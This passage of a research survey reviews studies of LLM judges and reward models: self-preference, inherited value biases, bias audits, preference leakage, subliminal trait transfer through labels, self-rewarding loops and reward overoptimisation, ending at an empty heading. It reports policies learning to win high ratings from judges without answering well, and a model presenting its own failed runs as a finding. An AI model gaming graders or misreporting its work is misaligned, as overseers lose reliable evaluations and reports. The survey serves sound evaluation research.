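Self-preference is harder to audit because a judge's own answer may deserve the high rating it gets. An auditor needs a separate measure of quality, such as the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met that standard on tasks from Epoch's own work. A model that preferred its own output on such tasks would be favouring work that did not meet the standard.

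An earlier round of the same project suggests how a model could overrate its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A model that misses such a flaw while doing the work may also miss it when grading.

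Feng's 2025 poster, *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, similarly reports that stronger models are better judges overall but lose more accuracy in the cases where they are wrong themselves. Zhou and colleagues would class this as error rather than bias, since it comes from a lack of knowledge. The distinction matters less for training, because a judge that shares a blind spot with the policy will pass the same mistakes every time.

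*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models that they were a different model and found that their preference followed the assigned identity. This effect should be small when the grading prompt names neither the judge nor the author. Such a prompt wouldn't remove a preference for familiar style, which doesn't require the judge to know who wrote the answer. Feng found that altering answers to hide their authorship can make judges more accurate, although some alterations didn't help.

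These causes probably combine differently from task to task, which would fit the uneven results on rubric grading described earlier.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, on preference labels. The reward model's biases could therefore come from the base model or from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) separated these two sources.

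Researchers first examined ten leading reward models, each based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, two families of open models. They gave each one 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Psychologists had already sorted some of these words into two groups, agency, which covers individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

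The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It also appeared at the top of the rankings, which matters most for training. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

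The same split appears in the base models before any reward training. If *p* is the probability that Gemma gives a word as the answer and *q* is the probability that Llama gives it, the researchers score the word as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The second factor is, up to a constant, the implicit reward from the DPO derivation. It shows which words training would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama. The first factor filters out junk tokens that neither model would produce. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

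The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs from a different dataset removed most of the gap. But a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs, and two public reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000. Those two public models were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

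One-word answers are a narrow test, though an earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in slightly longer ones. If the result holds for ordinary answers, a reward model trained on AI feedback inherits values from both the judge that labels its training data and the base model it is built on. Using the prompted judge directly removes the influence of the reward model's base model but keeps the judge's own leanings. Christian and colleagues found the split between agency and communion in instruction-tuned models, the kind that developers use as prompted judges.

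### Whose opinions reward models favour

A second audit, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared seven open reward models with American public opinion. It gave them multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, turned each model's scores for the options into percentages, and measured how close these came to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

On a second set of questions, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. These figures are hard to interpret because multiplying a model's rewards by a constant changes its percentages without changing its ranking of the options. A model whose rewards are close together may match a divided public just because its percentages are spread across the options.

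The order of the groups is more informative, and it was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models agreed most closely with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The models varied more on stereotypes. In one test, two of the seven models mostly gave their highest reward to the stereotyped sentence, while several others showed no clear preference.

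Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a demographic group in the prompt. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the description. A developer therefore can't rely on a sentence of instructions to correct a reward model's leanings.

This audit can't show where the opinions come from, because the seven models differ in both base model and preference data. Elle collected most of the results in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

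### Base model or preference labels?

Experiments by Christian and colleagues show that the base model affects a reward model's broad values, since they kept everything else the same. Biases towards length and style seem to depend more on the labels. The best evidence for this comes from reward models in JudgeBiasBench that happen to share either a base model or a training set.

Two models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series were trained on the same developer's data but from different bases, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both had an average flip rate of 11.4%, with similar results on most individual biases. Two other reward models, trained on different data from the same Llama base, had roughly twice that rate. An older Skywork model flipped 20.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 flipped 23.3% of the time, although its accuracy on unaltered pairs (83%) matched that of the newer Skywork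 model. The training methods may also differ, so these comparisons aren't controlled experiments, but they suggest that better preference data can remove a good deal of style bias.

### Are dedicated reward models less biased than prompted judges?

A good reward model is less biased than a prompted judge built from the same base, but not less biased than the best prompted judges. Zhou and colleagues make the most direct comparison, because they tested both kinds of grader on the same altered pairs. Scalar reward models score each answer alone, so the position bias test and two others don't apply to them. The table gives flip rates for some of the nine remaining tests and an average over all nine, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

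| Change | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (prompted) | Qwen3-8B (prompted) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (scalar) | Selene-1-Mini (trained judge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 11.2% | 41.2% | 12.5% | 38.2% | 23.9% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.2% | 35.2% | 47.9% |
| Confident tone | 5.9% | 17.7% | 7.0% | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| Agreeing with the user | 8.1% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 19.8% | 30.0% |
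| Stated gender | 10.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 17.4% |
| Stated race | 12.7% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 39.3% | 19.5% |
| All nine | 8.5% | 20.8% | 11.4% | 23.3% | 27.6% |

Reward training cut Qwen3-8B's average from 20.8% to 11.4% and its length bias by more than two thirds, but did not reduce its formatting bias. The much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 had slightly lower averages than any of the reward models. A developer restricted to a small judge would probably reduce these biases by switching to one of these reward models, but a developer who can use a strong prompted judge would not.

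The four generative judges trained to grade did worst, with averages from 28% to 52%. Most of them are old and small, so their scores are weak evidence about the method. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training recipe matters. On a test with human labels, two older trained judges agreed with people 66% and 67% of the time, below the 70% for Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained to judge. The paper's own 8B judge, trained specifically to ignore order, length and formatting, reached 77%, against 70% for its base model.

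JudgeBiasBench's filter may distort the comparison. It kept only the rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a prompted judge, still agreed with the human label. If strong general models tend to misjudge the same rewrites, the filter removed many of the pairs that Claude would have misjudged.

The results on gender and race, where most of the scalar reward models look worse than the prompted judges, are also hard to interpret. The researchers added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer and left the other unchanged. A reward model that penalises any irrelevant opening would look prejudiced on this test. Repeating the test with an equally irrelevant sentence, such as one about a hobby, would have shown whether the models were penalising the mention of gender or race in particular.

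### How the biases compare with those of human raters

Early studies measured how often judges agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But two judges with the same agreement rate can affect training very differently, depending on whether their mistakes are random or all in the same direction.

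Human raters have systematic biases too, but a labelling project usually employs many people, so their individual biases partly cancel out, though biases that most people share do not. A single AI judge applies the same biases to every label, which is a reason to expect more consistent bias from AI feedback even when it is as accurate as human feedback.

JudgeBiasBench can't measure biases that judges share with human raters, because it treats the human label as the truth. If raters chose an answer for its length, a judge that discounted the padding and chose the other answer would be marked wrong. The audit also discards pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro disagrees with the human label, though these might have shown where people and models differ. In the gender test, where the only change was a short added sentence, this removed 173 of the 500 pairs. Asking people to judge the same altered pairs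 would give a direct comparison.

The survey audit shows that human preferences depend on who is asked. A reward model can be close to one group of raters and far from another, so its measured bias depends on which group is used as the standard.

### From a fixed set of answers to a policy in training

All of these audits score answers chosen in advance. A policy in training produces new answers and moves towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that no auditor thought to test. Feuer and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee on how far a judge's scores can move, but they stress that it covers only the answers and kinds of change used to establish it. The exhaustive search by Christian and colleagues comes closer to what a policy would find, because it locates the highest-scoring answers directly, but it can't be extended to answers of ordinary length because there are too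 many to list.

A flip rate also leaves out the size of the bias in reward, which affects the KL-penalised policy directly. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the better answer's average lead fell from 4.36 to 4.01 after the changes. A shift of 0.35 rarely reverses a lead of 4, so the audit records few flips. But if two answers are equally good and start out equally likely, a bonus of 0.35 would make the favoured one about 33 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1. A grader with a low flip rate could therefore still change a policy substantially.

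## Training experiments that trace a judge's bias into the policy

Experimenters can show how a judge affects a policy, which an audit can only suggest, by training policies with different judges and keeping everything else the same. Training may copy the judge's bias into the policy, amplify it (immediately or over repeated rounds), or not pass it on. Showing that the bias is absent requires a test sensitive enough to detect a shift. To distinguish a judge's bias from a preference that people share, experimenters also need a matching policy trained on human feedback, which most have not included.

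### One set of rubrics, five judges

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest design because only the judge changed across its five training runs. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had only learned to predict text, on the same medical questions and their rubrics. The judge read the question, the answer and the rubric and gave one overall rating, which GRPO used to update the model. The team then tested each policy on HealthBench, where a judge model checks answers to health questions against written criteria.

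| Training judge | HealthBench score | Score after regrading by GLM-5.3-Flash | Answers that reach the length cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | not reported | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.290 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | not reported | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 43% |

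The gap between the best and worst judge is 0.043, slightly more than the worst judge's policy gained over the untrained model. The length figures, which come from a random 1,000 of the questions with answers capped at about 4,000 characters, differ far more. GRPO can itself lengthen answers, but every run used it, so it can't explain a range from 16% to 97%. The setup also left plenty of room for bias, because the researchers set β to zero and only the short run of 100 steps kept the policy near its starting point.

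It is harder to tell how much of the extra length was padding, because rubrics often ask for completeness and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.322 on the full test, where it had room for 8,192 tokens. On the 1,000 questions, where the cap cut off nearly all its answers, it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run more than halved the average answer length and raised the score on those questions from 0.296 to 0.314. But the cap had truncated 43% of the unpenalised answers, so the comparison favours the shorter ones. The training method also affected length. With the same judge, updating only a small set of added weights left 1% of answers at the cap, with almost the same score.

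GPT-4o-mini did the HealthBench grading and also judged one of the training runs, so the policy from that run may have scored well by matching its judge's biases. To check, the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, regrade the saved answers. The score fell by 0.007 for the policy trained with DeepSeek as judge and by 0.031 for the one trained with GPT-4o-mini, which turned a tie for first place into a clear lead for the DeepSeek policy. An extra policy trained with GPT-4o, a larger model from GPT-4o-mini's family, fell the most, by 0.051. GLM has biases of its own, but these drops are the experiment's best evidence of copying, because they are what one would expect if the two policies trained with GPT judges had picked up something that GPT models score higher than other graders do.

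In additional runs that tested a method of combining judges, GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model rated the same 25,600 answers. They disagreed strongly on about a quarter of them, and in 99.6% of those cases GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating. One rubric required answers to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. An answer that argued the opposite got 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from DeepSeek. GRPO would cancel out a rating increase that was the same for every answer, but inflated ratings for answers that break the rubric reduce the penalty for breaking it.

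The evidence that the judge affects correctness is weaker. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with an answer key, and trained five policies per judge. Average accuracy per judge ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, and DeepSeek's policies, near the top in medicine, came last. But when they retested one policy per judge with the answer options in ten different orders, accuracy ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%.

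Nobody measured how strongly each judge preferred long answers before training, so the experiment can't show whether the policies copied that preference or amplified it. It also didn't include a policy trained on human feedback, which might have lengthened the answers too.

### When the evaluator is related to the teacher

The regrading result has a parallel in models that learn from another model's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the copies against one another. They call it preference leakage when a judge overrates a model because that model learned from the judge or from a related model.

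The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average it gets from both judges. If each of two judges awards its own student 60% of the wins, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 24% with Mistral-7B as the student and 28% with Qwen-2.5-14B. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% and 22%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was about zero with both student models, even though each judge was again grading its own student. All the large scores involve Gemini, so having taught the student can't be the whole cause. GPT-4o and Llama may write more alike.

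This comparison shows that a student can absorb a model's style and that the same model may then overrate the student, which makes some older results on AI feedback harder to interpret. It doesn't show feedback passing on a bias, because no student learned from a judge's verdicts. It also didn't include human feedback or a human verdict on which judge was closer to the truth.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested how much AI feedback adds to fine-tuning on another model's answers. Developers at the time often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, the teacher, and then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4, the critic. This second step could raise the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But models fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers without any feedback did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's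 feedback helped them little. The researchers found the same pattern with Claude as teacher and critic. Most of the apparent gain from feedback had come from using a critic stronger than the teacher.

Sharma and colleagues use a simulation to explain this. It has 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers rank around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers rank around the 40th. Feedback improves the student, but it remains worse than the teacher because its samples contain few top answers for the critic to reward. The same limit should apply to bias, since a judge can only reinforce a trait that appears in the policy's samples.

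In each of their experiments, they also used the critic to evaluate the finished models. They expected this to favour AI feedback, because the critic that grades the policy also supplied the preferences it trained on. *Preference Leakage* suggests it could also favour imitation, if GPT-4 overrates students that write like GPT-4. The experiments didn't measure either effect or train any model on human feedback, so they can't show whether a bias was copied, amplified or absent. They do show that a higher win rate after AI feedback may have little to do with the feedback.

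### When people grade the result

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent trained a 13-billion-parameter model with distilled feedback from GPT-3.5, then had people grade its answers to 240 prompts of 12 kinds. The graders chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which model had written which. They also marked each answer as satisfactory or not, and a satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and useful.

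Midway through training, the policy had a 58% win rate against its starting point, but its share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.9% to 58.3%, and late in training it fell to 54.6%. The reward kept rising even though the average score on four standard benchmarks had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 by step 360, which is a clear case of overoptimisation.

The labels explain much of this. GPT-3.5 tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-styled answers whether or not they were right. Its choices matched human labels 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% in mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. The policy learned to add detail, some of it wrong. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave the line, while the trained policy quoted a much longer passage and added an inaccurate commentary.

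The policy therefore learned the labeller's preference for detail. This preference may not be a judge bias, because people also preferred detail when they compared answers side by side. Human preference labels might have had the same effect on the policy, but the Tencent team didn't train a policy on them. The experiment also doesn't show that training amplified the preference, because nobody compared its strength in the labels with its strength in the policy.

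The size of the fall is also uncertain, because 4.6 percentage points on 240 prompts is 11 answers. The fall didn't closely match the quality of the labels in each category, since satisfaction in mathematics stayed at 25% despite poor labels. A second policy with the same starting point provides stronger evidence that the labels were at fault. For this policy, GPT-3.5 checked answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against known solutions before ranking them, and satisfaction rose to 65%. That run also included 1,000 additional harmful prompts, so better labels weren't the only change.

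### Traits carried by labels and scores alone

Two studies from 2026 used an approach known as subliminal learning to plant a bias that leaves no visible trace in the answers, unlike a bias toward length and detail, which is easy to see.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continue lists of numbers five times per prompt. A second copy of the model acted as the judge. It computed each continuation's probability twice, once under a prompt that told it to love cats and once under a neutral prompt. The continuation whose probability rose most under the cat prompt became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer. The researchers trained one student model on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, then asked both to choose a favourite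 from five animals.

With DPO, the two students' preferences for cats differed by 13.3 points on the study's scale. Repeating the procedure gave differences of 13.2 points for lions and 1.4 for pandas. No list mentioned an animal, so choices between lists of numbers were enough to copy the trait.

These labels differ from ordinary verdicts because subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything else a judge responds to. When the judge simply named the list it preferred, the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. With a judge biased only by its prompt, the student trained on its choices showed the stronger preference on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, where 50% would mean no difference. Each figure comes from asking one pair of trained models fifty versions of one question, so a chance difference between the two training runs could skew it in either direction.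 Magistrali and colleagues trained a control student on neutral labels, but none on human labels.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) left out the subtraction and used GRPO. Their students, models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to each list. The judge was a copy of the student that had been prompted or fine-tuned to have a favourite animal. They paired each run with another that started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but whose judge had a different favourite. Comparing the two runs cancels out the part of the reward that both judges shared, which was nearly all of it.

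In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair, the student moved detectably towards its judge's animal. These shifts were small, with the odds of naming one animal rather than the other differing by roughly 2% to 18% between partner runs. When the students wrote answers, the choice changed in only two combinations, by less than one percentage point, and neither change would be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

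A further test shows that the scores caused the transfer. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi gave both partners the average of the two judges' scores. The policies still moved as far from their starting point as before, but the transfer disappeared.

The transfer came through ordinary patterns in the judges' preferences. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Transfer still occurred in three of six combinations when the judge was told that it hated the animal. The presence of the animal's name in the prompt seems to matter more than the attitude the prompt gives the judge towards it.

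Whether such a lean affects the student depends on the student's own weights. Judges from another model family also left traces of their animal in the scores, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them in any combination. They also detected none from larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, in any of the 16 combinations tried. Effects this small are easy to miss, so these results don't rule out transfer. But when all the combinations were pooled, the effect was clearly stronger when judge and student were the same model.

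The results were less consistent for judges told to love rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of 12 combinations showed a shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's taste and two away from it, so training can also push a student away from the trait planted in its judge. In the clearest case, a judge that liked harsh answers made a Qwen student describe itself as harsher. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

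A human-feedback control matters less in this design because the researchers planted the trait themselves and the partner run isolates it. It is harder to tell how far the result applies to ordinary judging. A log-probability contains much more information than a rating from 1 to 10, and Magistrali and colleagues' results with written choices suggest that much of the signal may be lost in ordinary judging.

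### Models that judge their own answers

If a shared origin helps a trait pass from judge to policy, a model that grades itself should be the most exposed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, presents a method for training a model this way. The model answers prompts, grades its own answers by following a grading prompt, and trains on the resulting preferences with DPO. The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

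The earlier example of a model that favours text it finds probable illustrates how repeated training could amplify a bias. One round of training turned a 60/40 split between two equally good answers into 69/31. Suppose each new round measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. If the original model remains the judge, the next two rounds produce splits of 77/23 and 84/16. If the latest policy becomes the judge each time, they produce 84/16 and 96/4, because the judge's bias grows along with the policy's.

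Real training need not follow this pattern. Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round in which the trained students wrote new lists and the biased judge labelled them. When they fine-tuned the students on the preferred lists alone, the gap between normal and reversed labels grew for all three animals (for lions, from 2.3 to 3.7 points). When they used DPO, the gap shrank for all three (for cats, from 13.3 to 8.2 points). The abstract mentions only the growth. The student changed between rounds while the judge's planted preference stayed the same, so this wasn't quite self-judging.

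Evidence against amplification comes from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. Their model writes ten chains of reasoning for each question. They rank these by the model's confidence in the final answer, then train the model on the ranking. They measure confidence as the probability gap between the model's two most likely tokens. With no outside labels, this training raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on common-sense questions from 54% to 61%.

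To look for bias, the researchers compared trained models with the originals on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution, and had GPT-4o pick the better answer. Models trained on arithmetic questions won 51% of the comparisons, and those trained on common-sense questions won 52%. They conclude that the method doesn't amplify safety-related biases.

This is a weak check. A win rate near 50% means that GPT-4o's verdicts favored neither side overall, but the answers could still have shifted in ways that don't affect those verdicts. Training lasted only one round and used questions with a single right answer, which had little in common with the test prompts. The reward was also based on confidence in a short final answer rather than prose quality, so many of the biases found in audits of judges had no obvious way to affect it. The team trained other models with a reward model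 built on human preferences, but left them out of the bias check.

One result from the same check suggests the opposite. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained on the XSTest prompts themselves, the win rate rose to 63%. They say this reinforced the model's cautious tendencies and count it as a likely improvement in safety. It could equally be amplification, which appeared once the training prompts brought out those tendencies.

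They also warn that repeated rounds could make a model drift towards confident but sycophantic reasoning. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a related problem in loops that rewrite prompts rather than update weights, where the search selected for the judge's errors instead of averaging them out. A better test of self-judging would run several rounds on open-ended prompts and have people measure specific traits, such as length or agreement with the user, after each round.

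## Training with and without a reward model

Most of the experiments above swapped one prompted judge for another. A smaller group of studies trained policies with different kinds of grader, which is the most direct way to test whether a dedicated reward model produces a better policy than a prompted judge.

### Direct and distilled feedback at Google

Lee and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons, varying the source of the labels and, in some runs, the size of the judge. Human raters ranked the resulting answers. In the table, the starting model is the policy before any reinforcement learning, and the length-corrected column estimates what the win rate would be if both summaries were equally long.

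| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Distilled AI feedback (large judge) against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Distilled AI feedback (large judge) against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Distilled AI feedback (extra-small judge) against the starting model | 68% | 59% | not reported |
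| Direct AI feedback (extra-small judge) against the starting model | 74% | 65% | 66% |
| Direct against distilled AI feedback (both with the extra-small judge) | 60% | 56% | not reported |

On a third task, harmless dialogue, raters marked each answer separately. They found 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human feedback and 88% after training on AI feedback.

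These runs include a policy trained on human feedback, which most studies of inherited bias lack. Summaries averaged 132 characters before training, 161 after human feedback and 164 after AI feedback. On this task, the AI judge seems to have added almost no length bias beyond what human labels produce. Correcting for length cuts both policies' lead over the starting model by more than half, so much of that lead came from length.

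The extra-small judge matched human labels on summaries much less often than the large one, but using it lowered the win rate only from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Using the judge's scores directly as the reward worked better than using a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a reward model can lose information when it learns from the labels, and can become outdated as the policy changes.

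Their own figures count against the first reason. The reward model trained on the extra-small judge's labels matched held-out human preferences 66% of the time. The judge itself matched them 63% of the time on a different sample, so distillation doesn't seem to have lost much accuracy.

Staleness is a more plausible explanation, but the two runs also differed in another way. The distilled labels came from comparing pairs of answers, and in 56% of pairs the extra-small judge picked the same position whichever order the answers were in. Averaging the two orders can turn such verdicts into near-ties that teach the reward model little. The direct judge was given one answer at a time, so it couldn't favor a position. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers partway through would have helped isolate the effect of staleness, but the researchers didn't report such a run.

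A reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences was also a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. The reward model trained on the large judge's labels was 77.9% accurate when the judge used a bare prompt, and 74.2% accurate when the judge used a detailed prompt and reasoned first. The less accurate reward model produced the better policy.

### A model in place of the human raters

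To observe overoptimisation, researchers have to measure true quality at many points during training, and paying people to do that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a gold-standard reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller scalar reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they trained policies on the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold-standard model.

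The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at *d* = exp(α/γ − 1), and its value there is γ*d*. Larger reward models had a smaller γ and about the same α. If α = 1, for example, lowering γ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A somewhat better reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality starts to fall.

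The fall in the gold score also suggests what kind of error the reward models made. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of reward then adds a fixed fraction of a point of quality, equal to quality's share of the total variance. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. Quality would rise more slowly than the reward but would never fall. Since the gold score did fall, the reward models must have had systematic errors or noise that wasn't normally distributed.

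A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would, but didn't improve the gold score it reached at a given distance from its start. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped once the reward model had at least about 2,000 comparisons, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, based on a gold standard with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As long as the policy was free to move far enough from its start, the gain in gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. AI labelling makes it affordable to go from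 100,000 comparisons to a million, but by this rule that would increase the gain by only about 10%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by picking the best of many sampled answers and by reweighting the policy's probabilities, so it may not hold exactly for PPO or GRPO.

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the gold-standard design to language-model judges. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers and that also served as a prompted judge in the five-judge medical experiment. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. To make the judges, the team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on these scores. They then used GRPO to train three policies on these judges for up to 1,200 steps, starting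 from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts held back from training.

Some of the fine-tuned judges returned only a score. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, wrote an analysis before giving a score. The team first trained these judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to bring their scores closer to gpt-oss-120b's.

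Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge's agreement with the gold standard, the usual test of a judge, from 41.7 to 87.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. But every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up overoptimised. Most reached the maximum reward of 9 from their training judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but still fell.

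Two common remedies, rubrics and KL penalties, also failed. In one test, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when grading the policies. The judge's agreement rose to 89.7, but the policies were still overoptimised. In the other test, the team trained the Llama policy on the same judge without rubrics, using KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1. None of these weights prevented the fall, which fits what Gao and colleagues had found with scalar reward models.

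Policies trained on the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters instead had gold scores that rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' agreement with the gold standard would not have predicted this.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' gold scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
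| 4B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Overoptimised |

The 4B judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning agreed with it slightly less often than the 14B judge without reasoning did, and slightly more often than the 4B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone. Of the three, only the judge that had imitated reasoning kept gold scores rising. An 8B judge that imitated brief reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse overoptimisation than one that used 200, and on average neither matched the judge that used about 980. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to prevent a decline in gold scores, but the decline was milder than with its non-reasoning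 counterpart.

When the researchers read the answers, however, they found that the highest-scoring policies had learned to get good ratings from judges, including GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, without answering well. The policies' rising gold scores are therefore poor evidence that their answers improved.

A judge that imitates the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, probably also inherits some of its weaknesses. A policy that exploits those weaknesses scores well with both judges, so the gold score keeps rising. A judge trained only on scores has more weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, so exploiting them lowers the gold score and makes the overoptimisation visible. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the failure of the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. If it is right, training passed errors from gpt-oss-120b to the small judge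 and then to the policy.

The study also tested a form of direct AI feedback, using the original Qwen3-4B as a prompted reasoning judge without fine-tuning. The rewards it gave rose quickly during training, but the policies improved very little when graded by gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with the fine-tuned 4B judge scored far higher. However, gpt-oss-120b had also supplied the labels for fine-tuning, which gave that judge a built-in advantage, so the result supports a dedicated reward model less than it seems to. Human raters might have found a smaller difference, or none, given how the policies achieved the best scores.

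### Turning a written verdict into a reward

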